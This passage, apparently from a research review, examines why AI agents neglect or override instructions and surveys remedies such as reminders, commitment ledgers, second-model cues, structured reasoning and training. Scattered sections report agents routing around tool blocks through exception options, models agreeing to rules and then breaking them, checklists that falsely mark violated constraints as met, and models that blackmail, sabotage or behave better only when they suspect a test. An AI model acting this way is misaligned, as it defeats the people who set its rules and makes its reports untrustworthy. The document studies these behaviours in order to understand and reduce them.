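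A drive to finish the task is a better-supported explanation. Pressure to finish increased violations of document rules by 11.4 percentage points. In a separate test, the researchers sent only a line identifying the message as automated, with no instruction to continue, and this made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. The agents were therefore responding to the demand to finish, not just to another turn. But they broke document rules in 32.2 percent of runs without added pressure, and a drive to finish can explain those violations only if an ordinary request is enough to create it.

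Deadlines had an even larger effect on the purchasing assistants. When the regulation was worded neutrally and the fine was small, an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9 percent or less in all 12 models. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked restored full compliance in only one of them. Okamoto and colleagues interpret this as a general weakness to urgency. But the certified suppliers needed seven or eight days to deliver, so the models may have been unable to meet both the deadline and the regulation.

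Models may also override an instruction because a shortcut is available. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time and not to process them in batches. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in ten out of ten sessions and then used a batch command in all ten. When Shin removed the tools for delegating the work, compliance rose from 0 to about 75 percent. This shows that the models could follow the procedure and suggests that the shortcut led them to break it. But removing the shortcut also makes compliance the easiest option, even for a model that never recalls the instruction after agreeing to it.

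Models may also override rules in documents because they give documents less authority. All 12 models in Lee and colleagues' study broke a rule more often when it appeared in a document than when the user stated it. This would make sense if training had taught them to give text from tools less authority, as some instruction hierarchies do. The difference might also arise because a user who states a rule along with a task implies that an unfinished result is acceptable. Low authority can't be the whole explanation, though, since the purchasing assistants set aside a regulation in their system prompt.

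The documents and requests differed in more than authority. In the request, the user stated the rule and identified the items it covered. With a document, the agent had to identify those items itself from what the tools displayed, for instance by noticing that a payment had only one signature. Some of the 27.5-point gap without pressure may therefore come from agents that recalled the rule but failed to connect it to the relevant item.

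The sampled violations support this in part. In 37 of the 178 cases, the agent broke the rule while running a test or by mistake, and in another 29 it misidentified the protected item or included it in a bulk command. In many of these 66 cases (37 percent of the sample), the agent may have known the rule without recognizing that the action would break it. But 63 agents used an exception option, usually after the tool had blocked the normal route. An agent that looks for a way around a block has usually noticed it, so most of these cases are probably overrides.

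### A test for override

To separate inert instructions from overridden ones, an experimenter can change the cue and the conflict independently. The test starts from a saved conversation just before the model acts. Some copies continue unchanged, some receive a cue that brings up the rule, and some lose the competing demand. A fourth group gets both changes. The two main measurements are

cue effect = compliance with the cue − compliance in unchanged copies

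conflict effect = compliance without the conflict − compliance in unchanged copies

In the travel example, the hotel costs $604.80 with tax and the customer's limit is $600. The software could cue the assistant by having it repeat its pricing rule before it writes the quote. The experimenter could remove the conflict by raising the limit to $700, which is better than deleting it because the conversation stays the same length and the assistant still has a budget to check.

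| Why the assistant omits the tax | Effect of the cue | Effect of removing the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is inert | Large | Small |
| The budget overrides the rule | Small | Large |
| The assistant doesn't see that the rule covers this price | Small | Small |
| The assistant can't calculate the tax | Small | Small |

Two more versions separate the last two causes. In one, the software adds that the listed price excludes tax and that the pricing rule applies to it. If the assistant now complies, it had previously failed to connect the rule to the price. In the other, a short prompt contains only the rule, the price and the tax rate. If the assistant still gets the total wrong, it probably lacks the skill.

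A cue can also add weight to an instruction. Okamoto and colleagues found that purchasing assistants often switched to a certified supplier when an employee just asked them to double-check. Most replies recommending an uncertified supplier had already mentioned the regulation, so the request probably worked by signaling doubt about the choice, not by reminding the assistants of the rule. The cue should therefore be as neutral as possible, and another set of copies should receive an equally long cue about an unrelated rule. If both cues help equally, the improvement comes from the interruption or the hint of scrutiny rather than the reminder of the pricing rule.

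Averages can also hide a mixture of causes, since the rule may be missed in some copies and overridden because of the budget in others. Reasoning traces can identify some of the overrides, because they may include a reason for setting the rule aside. If a trace doesn't mention the rule, it doesn't show whether the rule was missed or overridden.

DriftBench comes close to this design. The restated brief serves as the cue, and the neutral runs remove the conflict. For Llama, restating the brief reduced departures by 1 percentage point, while replacing the pressure with "Continue" reduced them by 41. Flash-Lite's figures were 4 and 49 points. Both models show the pattern of an override. Qwen's departures fell by 19 and 31 points, so it seems to have had both recall failures and overrides. The match is imperfect because the models restated the brief several turns before the final proposal. The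 neutral runs also had fewer additions to the study, and each addition is another chance to break a constraint.

Two new versions of Lee and colleagues' scenarios could test why agents violate rules stated in documents more often than rules stated by users. The first would keep the rule in the document but add a permitted way to complete the task. If agents still touched the protected item, the need to finish the task could not explain the violation. The second would leave the rule where it is and add a note beside the payment saying that the two-signature rule covers it. If violations then fell nearly to the level for user-stated rules, most of the gap would come from agents failing to connect the rule to the payment. If violations stayed high, the low authority of documents would be the better explanation.

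## Reminders and other cues supplied from outside

When a model fails to notice that an instruction applies, a person or the surrounding software can point it out. The customer in the travel example did this by asking about pricing rules. Developers can build similar cues into the software around a model, and the table shows six ways they might do so for the tax rule.

| Method | In the travel example | Stage it mainly repairs |
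|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The software copies the rule below the customer's latest message | Noticing |
| Event-driven reminder | The software adds the rule when a hotel search returns prices | Noticing |
| If-then wording | The rule reads "If you are about to state a price, add the tax first" | Noticing |
| Ledger of commitments | A list outside the conversation links the rule to any discussion of prices | Availability and noticing |
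| Second model | Another model reads the conversation and decides whether to mention the rule | Noticing |
| Enforcement by code | A program calculates the total or blocks a reply with the wrong one | Carrying out |

The first five methods can't do much about an override. They may give a rule some more weight, but in DriftBench, having Llama go over the brief again barely reduced its departures from the brief.

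### Repeating the instruction

Repeating an instruction at the end of the context makes it the last thing the model reads before it writes, and restores it if a summary has dropped the original. Mittal's closing reminder helped only slightly with short prompts, but repeating all the rules helped much more in MMMT-IF, where they were scattered over 20 turns.

The toy calculation of attention suggests that merely adding a second copy of a rule does little. In a context of 100,000 tokens, a rule with a score of 6 gets 0.4 percent of the attention, and two copies get 0.8 percent. It would take about 100 copies to reach the 29 percent that one copy gets in a context of 1,000 tokens. If a single repetition helps much more than this, the new copy must match the model's queries better than the old one did, perhaps because of its position.

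Software that repeats a rule at every turn does so even when the rule doesn't apply. A company with 40 rules would have to repeat all 40 each time, and models follow each rule less reliably when there are many. This is a reason to send a reminder only when its rule applies.

### Reminders tied to events

Coding agents are well suited to outside reminders because the surrounding software can track every file they open and every command they run. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one such agent, OPENDEV. Its developers found that an agent told in the system prompt to run tests after every edit may stop doing so late in a long session. They left the system prompt in place and added short reminders just before the points where the agent tends to go wrong. Eight detectors check the conversation after each round of work, and counters limit how often each reminder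 appears.

OPENDEV inserts its reminders as user messages. In early experiments, models followed these noticeably more often than reminders inserted as system messages, even though models are usually trained to give system messages more authority. This may be because models treat a new user message as something they have to respond to.

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, attached triggers to individual notes. For example, the software can insert a warning about a file when the agent first opens that file. Saha tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 on a feature for Apache Camel, a large open-source project. In one run, the agent had a memory tool containing four relevant notes and guidance on using the tool, but never used it in 114 turns. In three other runs, the software inserted notes itself. Two of those runs included the warning tied to a file, which appeared at the right moment both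 times. The software checked its triggers 75 times in these two runs, with no false alarms.

These samples are too small to show how often agents ignore a memory tool. The agents also didn't need the notes, since all 12 graded runs passed the tests, including three with no memory. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that software can deliver a note on time, but it doesn't show whether the note improves the result.

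Saha's other experiment tested whether facts stay available to the model, and its result is clearer. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten facts once and then read so much that the software had to summarize the conversation repeatedly. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were absent from 106 of 108 summaries. In a second run, the software kept the facts outside the conversation and reinserted them after each summary, and they appeared in the context all 138 times.

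### Wording that names the trigger

An if-then instruction needs no extra software, because its wording includes the cue. If-then plans help people by tying an action to an occasion. For a model, the "if" part puts words from the trigger into the rule, which should make the rule match the trigger better. Rewriting the tax rule this way may add little, since it already contains the word "price", but it could help more with a vague rule such as "Be open about costs".

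The nearest evidence comes from skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. *Cortex* (2026) contrasts them with a project's main instruction file, which is always in the context. A coding agent sees only a short description of each skill and must decide whether to open the rest. The description works much like an if-then instruction to open the file if the task is of a certain kind.

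How often agents do so varies enormously:

- GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 of its security audits in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none with the same software and the same skills.
- Agents opened an installed skill in 5 of 16 runs in *mimeo* (2026). The skills were profiles of well-known experts, and their descriptions didn't obviously bear on the tasks.
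- In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), agents read general workflow skills in nearly every run on one benchmark, but less consistently for tasks in investment banking and law.
- Qwen 3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened a revised skill in 89 and 88 percent of runs in *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026).

Agents do not always follow a skill even after they open its file. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, adding a rule to a skill raised the rate of the intended action by 23 points when the whole skill was already in the context, but by only 12 when agents had to open it themselves. Some of that gap may be an artifact of the test software, which showed agents only the first and last 2,000 characters of what they opened. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents ignored or misapplied a skill's guidance in 10 percent of cases.

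In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested three open models on 82 tasks. The models had the skills each task needed, along with up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. In a separate test, the same models saw the same list of skills and only had to choose the relevant ones.

| Irrelevant skills installed | Relevant skills opened while working | Relevant skills chosen when that was the only job |
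|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 73.9% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills present, the models could still recognize about three quarters of the skills they needed, but they opened only about a quarter. They rarely opened the wrong skill, and in 51.6 percent of runs they opened none. Comparing recognition with opening is close to testing the same information with and without asking the models about it.

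Measuring task success alone would miss much of the problem, because it fell only from 51.6 to 38.6 percent. On a subset of 37 tasks, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills reduced the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3 to 30.9 percent, but its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 percent. A strong model can often complete a task without the instructions. That is reassuring when a skill only makes the work easier, but not when it contains a rule the company needs the agent to follow.

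The researchers then looked for the cause on ten of the tasks, again with 1,000 irrelevant skills:

| Change | Relevant skills opened |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Prompt tells the agent to consider skills before starting | 44.6% |
| A separate step first narrows the list to five skills at most | 50.4% to 61.1% |
| Placeholders of similar length replace the irrelevant entries | 63.9% |
| No irrelevant skills | 73.5% |

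The placeholders kept the context about as long as before, so length alone can't explain the original failure. The irrelevant descriptions must have competed with the relevant ones. A general reminder to think about skills recovered less than half of the loss. In one run with this reminder, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills but opened only the first.

If skill descriptions do work like if-then instructions, these results show a limit to the method. Each conditional instruction adds a condition for the model to check as it works, and a thousand of them interfere with one another. The experiment didn't compare descriptions that name a trigger with ones that don't. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of 20,400 trials that will make this comparison. Some of its descriptions will include a sentence such as "Use when a server needs to access header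 values."

### A ledger of open commitments

People who can't rely on remembering a promise write it down with a date. Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, built a similar ledger for an assistant that searches a user's notes. An entry contains an action, links to the relevant notes, and either a date or a condition, as in "when the vendor quote arrives, reconcile it against the June estimate". Ordinary search ranks notes by how similar they are to the user's latest message. The ledger raises the score of a linked note once the date arrives or the condition is met:

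adjusted score = similarity × (1 + 0.3)

A note with a similarity of 0.40 thus rises to 0.52 and can rank above notes that are somewhat more similar to the message. An unrelated note stays near the bottom. No language model has to run at this point, so using the ledger takes almost no compute.

Groff tested it on 48 artificial dialogues modeled on TriggerBench. A language model wrote them without access to the similarity scores. Only 17 percent of the first batch and 29 percent of the second were hard for similarity search, meaning that the commitment ranked in the bottom half of the earlier messages. In the rest, the trigger was similar enough to the commitment for the search to rank it in the top half.

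On the 22 hard tasks, the ledger put the commitment among its top five results in 21 cases. Similarity search never did, because Groff defined these tasks as ones where similarity search fails. The easier tasks are a fairer comparison, and on those the ledger raised the success rate from 55.4 to 100 percent.

These results assume perfect ledger entries, because Groff built them from the answer key. A real assistant would have to recognize a commitment in passing conversation and predict what would make it relevant. Even with perfect entries, the program that checks conditions recognized only 13 of 16 reworded triggers. Groff also measured only whether the search found the commitment, not whether the assistant then acted on it.

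How common hard cases are may depend on the kind of commitment. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* ranked the messages in TriggerBench's shorter conversations by similarity to the trigger. The early remark ranked first in 71 percent of the cases where the user had set a rule, but in only 13 percent of those about objects and states, such as the cello in the trunk. A ledger may therefore be less necessary for a company's explicit rules than for a user's casual remarks.

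Unlike similarity search, a ledger can also record when a commitment is finished. In the same study, a similarity threshold gave false alarms about 4 percent of the time in conversations without the early remark, and 14 to 17 percent of the time when the remark was there but no longer mattered. Groff's ledger gave none in 53 cases of the second kind, again using perfect records of what the user had finished.

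### A second model that decides when to remind

The methods so far depend on someone specifying the trigger in advance or on the working model recognizing it. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used a second model to decide when the agent needs a reminder. At regular intervals, this model reads the agent's recent work and updates a store of requirements, facts and failed attempts. It then either writes a short reminder for the agent's next step or sends nothing. Its instructions discourage it from giving general advice or repeating anything the agent can already see in its latest observation.

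When Claude Opus 4.6 gave the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6 to 45.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55 to 61.8 percent on a test of customer service. Wu and colleagues found that reminding the agent selectively worked better than reminding it every time or simply showing it the store.

Opus 4.6 is a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, so some of the gain could come from its better judgment rather than from the reminders. When Opus gave reminders to another copy of itself, the gains were 2.4 and 2.5 points. These may be better estimates of what the reminders add, although a stronger agent also has fewer lapses to correct. The tests also measure success at whole tasks, which reminders can improve by preventing repeated mistakes as well as by bringing back neglected instructions.

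### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) compares several kinds of help on tasks that require remembering to act. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to test prospective memory in people. The agent plays through seven days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses one of three ordinary activities, and decides whether to carry out any of its 81 errands. Some errands depend on a time, such as taking medication at 21:00, and others on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The list of actions includes decoys, and the agent must check a clock, email or another source to find some of the triggers.

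The score balances missed errands against false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + false alarms + missed actions)

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight configurations. In three of the configurations, the agent gets periodic reminders to consider checking its sources. The agent sets up the reminders itself in one of these, and they arrive automatically in the other two. The last three configurations use a team of agents, with different rules for combining their proposals.

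| Configuration | Average F1 | False alarms, all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent without help | 60.0% | 199 |
| To-do list that the agent maintains | 62.8% | 134 |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 178 |
| Reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| Reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |
| Team, coordinator decides | 45.2% | 273 |
| Team, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 |
| Team, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 |

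The summary of *PM-Bench* attributes the best score, 65.1 percent, to a GPT-5.4 agent, but the detailed results show that this figure is the average of all eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 percent in that configuration.

No configuration was best for every model. Optional reminders worked best for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B, and the to-do list worked best for three other models. GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large did best with no help. Optional reminders have the highest average largely because of Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42 to 71.9 percent. Without that model, optional reminders raise the average by 1.5 points and the to-do list raises it by 2.4. Each model went through the same week once per configuration, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

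The automatic reminders did more harm than good on average. They more than doubled the number of false alarms, which suggests that agents took a reminder to check as a hint that something was due. They also did little for errands whose trigger appeared only in a source other than the clock, such as email. Even with a reminder every 30 minutes, agents completed only 15.8 percent of these on time.

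The system in Bei, Liu and colleagues' *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (November 2026) does considerably better on the same simulated week. It keeps a list of pending intentions with the messages that support them. At each step, it checks separately whether an intention is still open and whether the situation calls for action. It removes a one-time errand from the list once the agent has carried it out. In one case, the user scheduled a call to an insurance desk and later canceled it. The new system avoided the errors of two other memory systems, which both proposed the call too early because earlier events were related to it. One of them also proposed it again after the cancellation.

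Bei and colleagues also tested Wu and colleagues' system, using one model for both the reminders and the work:

| Model | No added memory | Second model gives reminders | List of intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |

The reminders raised F1 by about 20 points here without help from a stronger model. Unlike the scheduled reminders in PM-Bench, they also reduced false alarms by more than half, so the effect of reminders depends on who decides when to send them.

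The additional advantage of the intention list is less certain. For the two Claude models, the system also learned from the benchmark's grading after each simulated day, feedback that an assistant would not normally have. With GPT-4o, the researchers left this component off, and the advantage shrank to one point. In another test with the Claude models, discarding all pending intentions whenever a new event arrived lowered the score by only about 2 points. The agent could still read earlier events in its context, so much of the benefit may come from checking what is due before acting rather than from storing the list.

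### False alarms multiply with the number of memories

An assistant that keeps notes for years can also bring up memories wrongly more often as they accumulate. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* measured this in long simulated chat histories, comparing each new message with every stored memory and bringing up the best match if its score passed a threshold. A threshold that gave false alarms 5 percent of the time with 8 memories gave them 84 to 100 percent of the time with 2,048, depending on the scoring method and on whether the user asked about the memory outright.

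Each irrelevant memory is another chance for an accidental match. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at *a* with *N* memories, the threshold must be high enough that each irrelevant memory crosses it with a probability of only

*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/*N*)

With *a* = 0.05, *p* is about 0.0064 for 8 memories and 0.000025 for 2,048. The assistant can meet the second requirement by raising its threshold, but then it misses more of the memories that matter.

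How many relevant memories the assistant misses depends on how well the scores separate them from irrelevant ones. Suppose, for example, that the scores for relevant and irrelevant memories follow bell curves of equal width, and that the relevant memory scores three standard deviations higher on average. The third column gives the ceiling on how often the assistant can then bring up the right memory. The last column shows what the researchers measured for a simple similarity score at 5 percent false alarms.

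| Memories | Permitted rate per memory (*p*) | Ceiling in the example | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0064 | 70% | 70% |
| 128 | 0.0004 | 36% | 32% |
| 2,048 | 0.000025 | 15% | 7% |

The calculation assumes that the scores of irrelevant memories are independent and follow the same distribution, that the store contains exactly one relevant memory, and that the assistant brings up only the best match. Real memories often concern the same subjects, so their scores aren't fully independent. The researchers also prove that if every memory in the store is equally likely to be the relevant one, no other way of using these scores does better than comparing the best score with a threshold.

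Better scores would allow higher recall. In the example, recall of 70 percent with 2,048 memories requires a separation of about 4.6 standard deviations instead of three. A language model that reads the candidates may come closer to this than a similarity score does. On explicit questions, a 14-billion-parameter model given the five most similar memories out of 2,048 brought up the right one 28 percent of the time, with 4 percent false alarms, while the best similarity methods did so 17 to 22 percent of the time. When the user's message only hinted at the memory, the model brought up the right one 15 percent of the time, with 11 percent false alarms.

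The limit matters much less for a company with 30 standing rules than for an assistant with thousands of notes. It also applies differently to triggers that software can check exactly, such as the opening of a particular file. Opening a file with a similar name won't set off such a trigger, however many notes there are.

It also doesn't fully explain why agents neglect skills in a large library, since the same models chose far more of the right skills from the same list when choosing was their only task.

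### Rules that code enforces

The developer can enforce some rules with software instead of relying on the model to recall them. The travel company could have a program add the tax to every price before the prices reach the assistant, or recalculate each total and reject any reply that gets it wrong. This also keeps wrong prices from reaching the customer when the model recalls the rule but chooses not to apply it.

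It requires a rule precise enough for a program to check. "Every price must include tax" is probably precise enough, although the program has to recognize a price in ordinary prose, but "Don't pressure the customer" is too vague. Even rules about code are harder to check than they look, as the faulty checking programs in Voria and colleagues' study showed.

A block can also leave a way around it. Unfinished-Bench's payment tool blocked the normal route for releasing the money but left an exception option open, although the rule covered every way of releasing it. A developer who wants to enforce the rule has to find such exceptions before the agent does.

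### Who has to foresee the trigger

A critic could object that all these methods move the problem to the developer. The assistant no longer has to notice that the tax rule applies, but the developer has to think of every situation in which it might.

A fixed trigger generally works only in the situations its designer anticipated. If a travel company's software adds a tax rule to the model's context when a hotel search returns prices, it will miss a price that the customer pastes from an email. Groff accepts a similar limit, writing that the ledger cannot supply an intention that nobody expressed. *OPRD* (2026), which constructs reminders for coding agents, keeps only those whose trigger can be observed without knowing the correct answer. This requirement is sensible, but it rules out reminders for mistakes that nobody can recognize from the agent's visible work.

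Moving the problem from the model to the developer can still make it easier. The developer needs to think of a common trigger only once and has time to test it, while the model has to notice the trigger every time it appears, in the middle of another task.

The objection is weaker against a second model, which doesn't need to foresee when an instruction will matter. It only has to recognize that one matters now, without also planning a trip or fixing a bug. The skill experiment shows how much this can help, since the models recognized most of the relevant skills when choosing them was their only task. Developers can therefore reduce the difficulty as well as move it.

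But a second model can miss things too. The models in that experiment failed to choose about a quarter of the relevant skills, even when that was their only task. A second model is most useful for triggers that no developer would list, such as a user's arrival in a taxi with a cello in the trunk. To remind the user about the cello, the second model has to connect "I've arrived" with a remark from much earlier in the conversation, without an outside cue.

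## Training and reasoning that lead a model to recall its own principles

A model working alone also has to connect "I've arrived" with the cello, without a second model to point out the connection. It might help if the model had a habit of asking, before every reply, whether anything in the context applies now. This question can cue any instruction in the context without mentioning its subject, such as cellos or taxes. Developers can request this habit in a prompt or try to instill it through training.

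### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning step that mentions a rule can act as a cue for it. Suppose the travel assistant writes "This total has to include tax" just before it calculates a price. If this sentence is relevant enough to score 12 in the toy calculation of attention, where the original rule scores 6, it gets 62 percent of the attention at 100,000 tokens, compared with 0.4 percent for the rule. The sentence also applies the rule to this hotel, so the model has less to work out.

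But something has to bring the rule into the reasoning first. An assistant that reasons only about neighborhoods and dates adds text that competes with the rule without reminding itself of the rule.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning often lowers compliance. They told models to think step by step before answering prompts from IFEval, which has simple rules, and ComplexBench, where constraints build on one another. Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in all 14 on ComplexBench. The table shows the share of constraints four of these models satisfied. In the "review" columns, the model also evaluated its reasoning and its draft, then revised them.

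| Model | Simple: direct answer | Simple: reasoning | Simple: reasoning and review | Complex: direct answer | Complex: reasoning | Complex: reasoning and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 55.8% | 54.9% | 49.1% |

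The two strongest models lost less than a point on the simple rules, while Llama 3 8B lost 16. Models with built-in reasoning also did only slightly worse than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 followed 83.3 percent of the simple rules, compared with 85.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, though their training also differs in ways unrelated to reasoning. The finding may therefore apply mainly to models that reason poorly. In TriggerBench, extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 catch more risks but didn't reduce its false alarms.

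Li and colleagues reviewed the cases where reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning helped with rules that take some planning, such as using the letter q six times or writing exactly 15 capitalized words. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and overlooked a word limit, or when it added something helpful that a rule prohibited, such as an English explanation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language.

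They also measured how much the model attended to the words stating the constraints in the prompt as it answered, and found that it attended to them less after reasoning. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. Reasoning lengthens the context, so almost everything in the prompt gets a smaller share of attention. A model that has restated a rule in its reasoning can also follow the restatement, which the measure doesn't count. Comparing reasoning that named the rule with reasoning that didn't would be more informative.

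*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested the effect of reasoning length by making a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, keep reasoning when it was about to stop. The longer it reasoned, the less well it followed instructions, possibly because reasoning puts more distance between the request and the answer. Repeating the constraint after the reasoning improved compliance but modestly reduced problem-solving accuracy. The improvement fits the distance explanation, although repeating a rule may also improve compliance regardless of distance.

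### Listing the rules that apply

A model told to "think step by step" may or may not think about the rules. A developer can instead require it to write down the applicable rules before it drafts anything. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) tested a similar method in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, using a framework for customer-service assistants. The model answers a fixed set of questions that remind it of critical instructions as it works. It succeeded in 90.2 percent of tests across 87 scenarios, compared with 86.1 percent when it reasoned freely and 81.5 percent when it answered directly. Free reasoning helped here, unlike in Li and colleagues' tests. The fixed questions added only about four points over free reasoning, equivalent to three or four scenarios, and the results come from the framework's own developers.

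Listing can make a model notice what it had overlooked, as the narrowing step did for many of the skills agents had missed. But the model may still not use what it lists, as the diary companion often didn't.

The list also has to be selective. If the travel company has 40 rules and the assistant copies out all of them, the tax rule is closer to the answer but still competes with the other 39. An entry such as "I am about to quote a hotel rate, so the tax rule applies" works better because, like an if-then plan, it states the occasion along with the rule. To write that entry, the model has to recognize the occasion, which is the step that fails when an instruction goes unused. Writing the list makes this step easier by turning it into a separate task.

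### Checking a draft

One advantage of checking over listing is that the draft already contains "$540", a concrete detail to match against the rule. To list the rule before writing, the assistant has to predict that it will quote a price.

The results in the table are mixed. Of the 13 models for which Li and colleagues give figures, 10 complied with simple rules more often when they reviewed their work after reasoning than when they only reasoned. Only seven did better than when they answered directly, so in the other six the review didn't fully reverse the harm from reasoning. On complex instructions, reviewing its work lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by almost six points. When constraints depend on one another, a revision made to satisfy one can violate another.

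A model can also review its work without actually checking it. The checklists in DriftBench marked as satisfied nearly all the constraints that the proposals had stretched or broken. An assistant can easily write "tax included: yes" by habit. That would be harder if it had to copy each price from the draft and show the tax it added, though a program could check the tax more reliably.

The draft may also interfere, as students' own poor answers did in Perfetto and colleagues' riddle experiments. If so, writing a list before the draft should work better than using the same list to check the draft afterward. Running both on copies of the same conversation would test this.

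Since reasoning helps in some cases and hurts in others, Li and colleagues also tried using it selectively. When models could decide whether to reason, three Llama models scored exactly the same on the simple rules as when they always reasoned, perhaps because they nearly always chose to reason. A separate classifier, trained to predict when reasoning would help, raised Llama 3 8B from 59 to 69.7 percent, still below the 75.2 percent it reached without reasoning.

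### Turning up attention to an instruction

Software with access to a model's internals can raise an instruction's influence without adding any words. This is called attention steering. In *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro and colleagues (2025) multiply the attention on the instruction's tokens by a constant and then rescale all the shares so that they again add up to one. With a multiplier of *k*, the share of the tax rule in the toy calculation becomes

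*k*e^*s* ÷ (*k*e^*s* + *n* − 1)

If the rule has a score of 6 and the context has 100,000 tokens, a multiplier of 100 raises the rule's share from 0.4 to 29 percent. Including 100 copies of the rule would raise the share by the same amount but would lengthen the context.

Extra attention also made a very small model follow the prompt "answer only in French" about three times as often. That rule applies to every word, so more attention to it is nearly always right. The tax rule applies only to prices, but a fixed boost would strengthen it even while the assistant describes the beach. If the software boosts 40 rules equally, each gets more attention relative to the conversation but not relative to the other 39. Attention steering therefore makes up for the dilution of a rule but doesn't help the model tell when the rule applies. Most companies that buy access to a model also can't change its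 attention.

### Learning to reason from a policy

A habit that depends on a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt does. In December 2024, OpenAI published a way to train the habit in, which Guan and colleagues describe in *Deliberative Alignment*. It has five steps:

1. The researchers start with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training.
2. They give it a request along with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer.
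3. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
4. They delete the policy from these examples and fine-tune the model on the rest, which means training it further to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and a judge with access to the policy scores the answers. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The judge doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, so that the model has less incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good.

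Deleting the policy from the context during training teaches the model to recall it, because the model can no longer copy the relevant passage. To reproduce the reasoning, the model has to recall the passage when it sees the request, so the request becomes a cue for that passage.

OpenAI's o1 models, which had this training, resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers than GPT-4o did, without refusing more harmless requests. In another test, safety training that included no encoded or foreign-language examples still carried over to requests in those forms, which suggests that the model had learned more than a list of suspicious phrases.

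In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research used the method against covert misconduct, such as secretly sabotaging a task. Schoen and colleagues report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, in tests that differed from the training. However, the trained models wrote more often that they might be being tested, and the researchers showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions. A situation that looked like a test could therefore serve as an outside cue to behave well, and some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

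The method is also better suited to OpenAI's policy, which is the same for every customer, than to a travel company's pricing rule, which exists only in that company's system prompt and may change next month. It can help the travel company only if the model learns a general habit of consulting rules, including rules it never saw in training. But the tests of o1 and o3 mostly measured how well the models applied policies they had been trained on.

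### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

A simpler technique leaves out the citations. The developer collects replies that a model writes with an instruction in its prompt, removes the instruction, and trains the model to give the same replies anyway. Askell and colleagues (2021) called this context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Ideally,

probability of a reply to the request alone, after training ≈ probability of that reply to the instruction and request together, before training

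The instruction then no longer competes with anything in the context, however long the conversation gets, but nobody can read it in the prompt or change it by editing a line. The trained model also copies its earlier lapses. If the assistant left out the tax in a fifth of the original replies and nobody removed those, the trained model learns to leave it out a fifth of the time. It may also learn to add tax without being able to state the rule, whereas a model can state an inert instruction but doesn't act on it.

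### Teaching Claude Why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a version of prompt distillation as part of a broader attempt to make Anthropic's Claude models act on their principles. Anthropic describes these principles at length in *Claude's Constitution*, which covers the values and behavior it intends for its models.

The researchers mostly worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases on average.

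The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI had behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Then they generated new replies to such dilemmas with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they removed before training. The best version of the instruction told the model to oppose deception, act transparently, and object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it more often explained its choice in terms of its values. Finally, they replaced the dilemmas with conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice.

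| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct in the test |
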